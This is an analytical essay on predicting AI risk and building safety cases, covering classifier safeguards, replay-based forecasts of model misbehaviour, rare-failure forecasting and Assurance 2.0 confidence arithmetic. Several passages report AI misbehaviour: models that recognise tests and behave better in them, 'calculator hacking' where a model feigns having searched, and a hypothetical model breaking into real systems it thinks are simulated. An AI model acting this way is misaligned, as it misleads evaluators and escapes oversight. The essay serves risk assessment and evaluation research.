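In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. One reason is that the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. The other is an artefact of the ranges, because the model calculates the mean of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. For values of 1, 10 and 100 the mean is 23.5, but for 5, 10 and 20 it is 10.8. An estimator who gives a narrower range can therefore halve the predicted risk without changing the most likely value.

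These risk models don't include safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, because they can get around the safeguards of closed models or modify models whose weights are public. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets such access. Suppose AI would triple the damage from $102 million to $306 million, but only 30% of attackers could get full access. The damage would then be 102 + 0.3 × 204, or about $163 million. The factor applies only to the increase, since attackers can do the first $102 million of damage without AI. An attacker blocked by one company's safeguards may also switch to another company's model. The safeguards then reduce misuse of the first company's product but hardly change the total damage.

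The models also leave out better defences, even though defenders can use AI too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise sets the benefit of AI to defenders at zero. This omission makes the predicted damage too high if defenders adopt AI quickly. One of the paper's success probabilities is also a placeholder until experts have estimated it.

There is little evidence that the totals are realistic. The ransomware figures imply that each group collects about $2.1 million a year. If all of an estimated 3,000 ransomware criminals earned at the same rate, they would collect about $600 million, compared with an estimated $813 million in 2024. The two totals are close, but the comparison only checks the calculation without AI, and many other combinations of factors would give a similar total. SaferAI says it has not yet validated the models against records of incidents.

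In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader argued that asking experts directly for the total damage would be more accurate, because the experts could allow for effects that the multiplication misses, such as more attacks when crime is more profitable and better defences when losses mount. The reader added that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, their disagreement does not show up in the model. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that when asked for a total they may each imagine a different scenario. It cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates, but conceded that multiplying the parts may cancel the gain. The objection is convincing for estimating the total, but the breakdown is still necessary for finding the step where attackers fail most often, because a total contains no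 information about individual steps.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a 2025 pilot survey in which cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the total damage that worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, would cause in 2026. When they were asked to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite-level attack code, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage roughly tripled, and the expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A year without such a worm would be weak evidence against this forecast, partly because AI may not have given that many attackers this ability.

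### Measured effects of classifiers

A factor for access would have to come from measurements of real safeguards. Anthropic protects Claude with constitutional classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers defended against a varied set of attacks in automated tests, including strategies they had not been trained on. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

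Nearly all conversations are harmless, so 0.38% is roughly the classifiers' false-alarm rate. The fallback after an alarm is a refusal, which can hardly cause the harm the classifiers are meant to prevent, so f in the monitor formula is close to zero and the benefit is about equal to the coverage. False alarms therefore make the product less useful but barely affect its safety. They still matter to the developer, because if one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, the classifiers refuse about 380 harmless conversations for each attempt.

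*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four earlier and later versions of a safeguard. The version intended for production starts with a check that uses the language model's internal signals and needs little computation. A second stage combines this check with a separate classifier. Human testers found the fewest serious weaknesses per thousand queries in this version. It also needed the least computing power, and Anthropic considered its refusal rate in the first week of real use acceptable.

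The number of weaknesses per thousand queries is useful for ranking the versions, but it does not measure coverage, because attackers choose their queries and thousands of people can exploit one serious weakness once it becomes known. The counting method may also favour stricter classifiers, because Anthropic included only queries from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter classifier pushes more testers over that limit, which adds queries to the count and lowers the rate even if the number of weaknesses stays the same.

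### Replaying real conversations

Anthropic's two refusal figures come from different systems, so they can't show whether a test before release predicts what happens after it. OpenAI has tested this on its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with one version of GPT-5, cut each off after a user's message and had the next version write the reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind was the predicted rate for the new version. After the release, the same checker examined real conversations with that version. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four versions between August 2025 and March 2026.

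The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across three releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure overstates the simulation's predictive skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and a forecast of no change would also get that right. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories.

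The simulation was better at predicting the direction of large changes. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases in which a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got it right in 7. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction by comparing two simulations, so an error that affected both equally cancelled out. The car simulations had the same advantage when one team compared two sensors with the same software. But a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change that much, so it can't tell which of its forecasts are more reliable.

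The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment. To separate this cause from changes in what users asked, they had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulation. Without the differences in the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since corrected the cause they suspect, but new forecasts are needed to test whether that was enough.

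Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This order prevented them from fitting the forecasts to the results, but the revised forecasts came too late to be used in the decision to release the model.

These forecasts concern a change of model, but a developer could test a classifier in a similar way by replaying recorded conversations with and without it. The replay would estimate false refusals well, since most harmless users don't change their requests because of a classifier. It would probably overestimate the reduction in misuse, because the recorded attackers wrote their requests to get past the old safeguards and can't adapt to the new one. Crash simulations have a similar weakness when they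 assume that drivers never change their habits.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private data, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with the private data to a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, which predicted the direction of change correctly in about 64% of cases. Such predictions are still useful to an independent auditor with no other source, although the result may not hold for other companies' models.

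Replaying the work of an agent is harder, because the agent edits files and sends requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Another model was shown a real recording and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases at first, and in 49.5% once the imitating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Guessing would be wrong in 50% of cases, but differences that the judging model missed could still affect the agent.

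### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. If people then have a billion conversations with the model, the failure occurs about 100 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests.

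Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the probability of the unwanted answer the query's elicitation probability, p. They can measure it even if the behaviour never appears in an ordinary test with one answer per query. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest p, so they study how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. They convert each p into a score:

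ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A result from extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls roughly along a straight line:

ln(share of queries above ψ) = αψ + β

The researchers fit α and β to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the highest score should be near the level that a share of 1/n exceeds, which is −(ln n + β)/α. Converting this back into a probability p_n gives

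−ln p_n = C · n^(−k)

where k = −1/α and C = e^(β/α). Since α is negative, k is positive and p_n grows with n.

Suppose that, in a test with 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. For these two probabilities, −ln p is 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces −ln p by a third. The forecast for the highest elicitation probability is therefore about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 among 100,000. A developer who saw no harmful answer in the test would learn from the forecast that one is likely to appear in wider use.

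The danger doesn't have to come from a single bad query. The probability of at least one unwanted answer to n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, this comes to 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on automatically written requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close, but a few large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates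 are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that suggested the answer contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

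These forecasts cover at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, but Jones and colleagues note that language models in use answer billions of queries a day. The method also assumes that future queries resemble those in the test and that attackers don't learn from failed attempts. A forecast for a new safeguard is therefore most credible for ordinary users who cause a failure by accident, and may be far too low for determined attackers.

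### Test awareness and imperfectly sealed tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it while working. But GPT-5.2 did sometimes mention alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, in its written reasoning. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. In replayed conversations, all measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

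Tests can underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model can distinguish them from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, the measured rate is about 0.11%. If it misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, the rate in use is about 0.96%, nearly nine times higher. More tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

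GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise tests largely by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations avoid most of these clues, but the figures for GPT-5.2 can't show that replaying conversations still works with a newer model.

A model that believes it is only being tested could also behave worse. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability and tells it that everything is simulated, but a misconfiguration has connected the test environment to the internet. The model might then break into a real company's systems, thinking they were part of the test. So developers can't correct their estimates simply by assuming that models behave better in tests than in real use.

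A risk model that assumes a sealed test environment gives such a break-in a probability of zero. To include it, an analyst would add a branch for a faulty seal. If a developer sets up 1,000 such tests a year and misconfigures one in 500, about two will have an open connection. The language model's caution might serve as a second safeguard, but the instruction that everything is simulated could weaken that caution. The instruction would not affect an automatic check that stops the test when it detects an outside connection.

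## How can a predicted benefit support a safety case?

A company that uses a predicted risk to justify releasing a system has to explain in a safety case why anyone should believe the prediction and what follows from it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three parts of a safety case. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claims, in steps that lead from detailed subclaims to one top claim.

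### A safety case for the monitor and fallback

Suppose the company with the runway camera wants to claim that its system will fail on at most 1% of demands during daytime landings in clear weather. It hasn't built the complete system yet, so it uses the ranges from the interval analysis, including the narrower range of 0.81–1.22% for the error probability p from 10,000 random tests. The table lists a possible source for each range.

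| Subclaim | Possible evidence | Top claim no longer follows if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| The AI component errs on at most 1.22% of images | 100 errors in 10,000 random tests | above 1.37% |
| The monitor catches at least 70% of errors | Tests on recorded errors | below 65% |
| The monitor raises false alarms on at most 5% of correct outputs | Recordings of earlier landings | above 5.5% |
| The fallback fails after at most 10% of alarms | 4 failures in 100 uses on an earlier aircraft | above 10.9% |

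With the worst value in every row, the formula gives a residual risk of 0.95%, just below the limit. The last column comes from a sensitivity analysis that changes one value and keeps the other three at their worst. All four margins are narrow, so small errors in the evidence could undermine the top claim.

The argument also needs two subclaims that are easy to overlook. The first is that the fallback's failures don't depend too strongly on the AI component's errors. If the fallback fails after more than 16% of the real errors that the monitor catches, the top claim no longer follows, even if the 10% limit holds for false alarms. The company should test the fallback on images that the AI component got wrong. The second subclaim is that the model includes every important way the system can fail. No calculation with the model can support this, so the company needs a hazard analysis and critical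 reviewers from outside the team.

### What the prediction can support

The prediction is most useful for choosing between designs. For example, the company can use the interval analysis to defend its choice of the better fallback, even if it can't defend the 1%.

It can also use the prediction to divide up a risk budget. In the worst case, missed errors cause failures on 0.37% of demands, fallback failures after real errors on 0.09%, and fallback failures after false alarms on 0.49%. The company could set limits of 0.4%, 0.1% and 0.5%, and make different engineers responsible for each. According to the model, it could also trade coverage for fewer false alarms. A monitor with only 60% coverage would still meet the overall limit if it raised false alarms on at most 3% of correct outputs.

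The prediction alone can't establish the 1% limit, because the finished monitor may differ from the planned one and real landings may differ from the test images. But once the system exists, the company can test a claim this modest directly. If the system fails at most four times in 1,000 random demands, the result supports the 1% limit with 95% confidence. For a limit of one in a million, such a test would take millions of demands, and the possibility of a flaw in the model would matter more than the calculated risk.

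A reviewer who receives only the figure of 0.95% can't check any of this. The company should also provide the range and source of every input, its assumptions about dependence, the results of the sensitivity analysis, and its record with similar models, including the predictions that turned out wrong. It should state in advance when it will withdraw the claim. In this example, it would withdraw the claim if a measured value crossed a limit in the last column, if it replaced the neural network or the camera, or if the aircraft started landing in fog.

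### How much credit should the AI component get?

The example relies heavily on the AI component being correct about 99% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely on AI as little as possible. In what they call the "dependability" perspective, engineers put simpler, well-understood guards around an AI component and base the safety case on the guards, while in the "trustworthiness" perspective, engineers try to show that the AI component itself is safe. Most designs fall between the two, depending on how much the safety case relies on the AI.

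Giving it no credit means setting p to 1 in the formula for the residual risk, which then becomes

H = 1 − c(1 − f)

With the worst values in the table, H is 37%. To keep H below 1%, the monitor and fallback would have to catch and safely handle 99% of errors by themselves. The planned safeguard is far too weak for this, so the company has to defend its estimate of p.

Some systems don't need such an estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a defined part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays, so the safety case doesn't depend on the AI that normally flies it. A self-driving car is harder to guard this way because a good guard must also recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, which usually requires AI. Changing the task may help.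 For example, a driverless shuttle on its own track doesn't need to recognise other traffic.

When the safety case does rely on the AI component, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) recommends combining four kinds of evidence: direct measurements of the failure rate, studies of the weaknesses that cause errors, measurements of how many errors the safeguards catch in operation, and steps taken during design, such as choosing better training data. Burton argues that one kind alone is usually not enough, because tests can't cover every input and a safeguard may miss the errors that matter.

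Burton therefore measures coverage separately for each class of error. Suppose 60% of a pedestrian detector's errors are false detections and 40% are missed pedestrians, and the monitor catches 95% of the false detections but only half of the missed pedestrians. The overall coverage is 77%, which would satisfy the second row of the table even though half of the missed pedestrians still go undetected. Burton notes that some classes may have no effective safeguard, in which case engineers have to prevent those errors during design. The framework shows what evidence to collect, but Burton's own pedestrian example contains no measurements, so it can't show whether the combined evidence would predict the real failure rate.

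### How sure is the argument?

Even a careful argument may be wrong, so Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, has reviewers search for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. In the runway example, one defeater would be "The fallback uses the same camera as the AI component". The company has to refute it, change the design, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), traditional safety cases had worked well for established safety-critical systems but floundered when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

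The assessors estimate their confidence in the argument as a probability only after this review. This probability is different from the one in the top claim. For example, the company may be 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two kinds of probability in the same way as Ord and colleagues. They weight the risk if the argument is correct and the risk if it isn't by the probability of each case. In the runway example, the risk is at most 0.95% if the argument is correct. If the argument is wrong because the fallback never works, every error and every false alarm ends in failure, and the risk could be as high as 6.2%. The company would have to be about 99% sure of its argument to keep the overall risk below 1%.

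That much confidence is hard to justify. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case for an advanced AI model. The developer claims that it would take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack. It would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The claim rests on seven judgements. If they are independent and must all be right, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each (0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993). Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the full safety case contains many more judgements.

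They also point out a circular problem. The developer monitors for new kinds of attack because it can't foresee them. But to judge how much risk remains if the monitoring fails, it would need to know what those attacks could do.

Barrett and colleagues used the two calculations that Assurance 2.0 offered at the time. One multiplies the confidence in all the subclaims, and the other adds up the doubts. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either for general use, because both give very low results for any large argument. Their new method depends on how the subclaims relate to each other.

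| Relation between subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in subclaims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each covers a different hazard | Average, weighted by share of risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10% | 90.5% |
| Independent evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% | 99.5% |
| Each step depends on the previous one | Multiply the confidence in each step | 48%, 81% and 56% | 22% |

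The last row is the shutdown example, with illustrative values from Barrett and colleagues. Multiplication is correct there, so the result is no less discouraging with the new method.

The second row assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent, as predictions for redundant sensors do. If everything that could be wrong with the first kind could also be wrong with the second, the combined confidence is only 95%, and the doubt is ten times as large as calculated. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by multiplying the calculated confidence by their confidence that the two are independent. If the latter is 90%, the result is just under 90%. This seems too low, because the first kind of evidence alone gave 95% and would still count if the two were related.

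### Do numbers for confidence mean anything?

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, had questioned such calculations years earlier. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they reviewed 12 methods and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. The methods' inventors had usually offered only an example with a plausible result. Some of the better evidence came from an experiment with 31 master's students, but its designers appear to have used the same answers to set up their method and to check it. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey didn't measure whether it did.

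One kind of counterexample involves a weak subclaim among many strong ones. Suppose a safety case covers 20 equally important hazards, with 99% confidence that the company has controlled each of 19 hazards and 10% confidence that it has controlled the last. The average confidence is about 95%, although the company has probably failed to control the last hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this can't happen in Assurance 2.0, because reviewers would reject the weak subclaim before anyone calculated an average. This answers the extreme case, but a subclaim with 70% confidence might well pass, so the final number is only as reliable as the reviewers' decisions about which subclaims to accept.

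Graydon and Holloway also showed that the result can depend on how an analyst divides the argument. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the analyst splits the first into ten parts, each with 95% confidence, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived. Weighting by risk solves the problem more directly, because the ten parts together then have the same weight as the original subclaim. An architecture model can supply these weights, but any failure it leaves out gets a weight of zero.

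Graydon and Holloway mainly asked for experiments or historical studies showing that the numbers are trustworthy, and Bloomfield and Rushby's reply provides neither. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the calculation as a supplement to review, useful for comparing arguments and finding weak points. It doesn't seem able to support much more than that for now. A company can reasonably use it to decide what to test next, but not to prove to a regulator that the company is 99% sure.

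### Warning signs in operation

Once the system is in use, the company can compare each subclaim with what happens. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, sets extensive requirements for "safety performance indicators". Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already occurred, such as accidents. Leading indicators give earlier warnings, such as a growing number of uncertain classifications.

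Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least one metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, it may have a dirty sensor. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably at fault.

For the runway camera, the alarm rate would be a useful leading indicator, because the company can count alarms without knowing which images the AI component got wrong. If the ranges in the safety case are right, the monitor should raise an alarm on 1.6% to 6.1% of demands. A long-run rate of 9% would show that at least one subclaim is wrong. But a rate within the range, such as 4%, would not prove the subclaims right, since a monitor that misses many errors could still reach that rate by raising more false alarms.

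Herd and Heinemann also propose a way to adjust confidence automatically. Their example is a program that detects traffic cones and found 2,334 of 2,440 in tests before use. In a simulated car, a monitor then checks whether the program misses too many nearby cones in each camera image. Confidence in the claim grows slowly while the monitor finds no violations and drops immediately when it finds one. Herd and Heinemann chose this rule for its quick response and acknowledge that it departs from Bayesian updating. It is therefore better suited to triggering an investigation than to estimating a failure probability for the architecture model. The rule also treats successive driving periods as independent, although a car may stay in the same bad weather for a long time.

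### Updating the failure parameters

To correct the prediction itself, the company can update its failure parameters with Bayes' rule. With the formula that Werling and colleagues used for BMW's sensors, the fallback's 4 failures in 100 uses on the earlier aircraft give a first estimate for f of 5/102, or 4.9%. Suppose it then fails after 24 of the first 200 alarms in service. Combining both sets of data gives

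f = (4 + 24 + 1)/(100 + 200 + 2) ≈ 9.6%

This is below the 10.9% at which the top claim no longer follows, but the service data alone give 25/202, or 12.4%, which is above it. If the failure probability were the same in both sets of data, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The old data probably describe different conditions, and the company should not use them to offset the higher failure rate in service. Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether old evidence still applies, so the safety case should state when the company will stop using it.

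Pooling data from different conditions can hide problems in the same way. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore keeps a separate estimate of the failure probability for each situation, such as rain at night. Before deployment, engineers divide the system's working conditions into situations and argue for bounds on the failure probability in each. In operation, each new success or failure updates the estimate for its situation. If the system assigns a probability of 80% to rain and 20% to snow, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in snow. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

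The researchers tried this with a neural network that detects people in images taken from cars. It found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or about 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22, and the estimated detection rate there was 25%. Because the sample is so small, the 95% range is wide, roughly 10% to 45%, but even the top of that range is well below the overall rate. A safety case with only the overall rate would give no reason to restrict use in fog.

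The method requires data on both the situation and whether the output was right. When Herd and colleagues deliberately counted some clear-day results as fog results, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. The network's results came from labelled images. In an operating car, someone would first have to find out which people the network had missed. In a separate simulation with 5,000 steps, the method recovered the known failure rates of eight situations, but the program always had the correct situation and outcome.

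CUBICS has so far covered only single components. A company could use the same approach for a monitor's coverage and a fallback's failures, and put the values for each situation into the architecture model. It would then see the conditions in which the safeguard helps or does harm.

Operating experience can also let a company start with a weaker claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that must eventually run for a billion hours without a critical failure. In its first year, with few copies in use, it may need to run for only 100,000 hours. With the tenfold gain from strong prior confidence mentioned earlier, about 10,000 hours of successful testing are enough to support that claim, and each year of use then supports a claim about the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider the approach ethical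 if the estimated risk is tolerable from the start. The method also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay much the same, which is doubtful for a frequently updated AI product.

### Do laws and standards require a prediction?

Frontier AI developers have little official guidance on how much evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues point out that standards for cars and aircraft link the required effort to the level of risk, but frontier AI has no such standard.

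The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring a prediction. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks, though the estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. They also agree to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about how well their safeguards work.

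California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. An Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws requires a company to predict what fraction of the risk a safeguard will remove. A company could still include such a prediction in its published framework, and an auditor could then compare it with later incidents.

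Standards for vehicles go further. ISO 21448, which covers dangers from the limitations of a system working as designed, requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, according to Burton. Werling and colleagues explain that, for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision, the standard suggests translating the whole-vehicle limit into requirements for components but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in vehicles, assumes that someone has already done this. A car maker that follows these documents therefore needs numbers for its AI components and safeguards but has to choose how to derive them. BMW derived its numbers with an architecture model and simulation.
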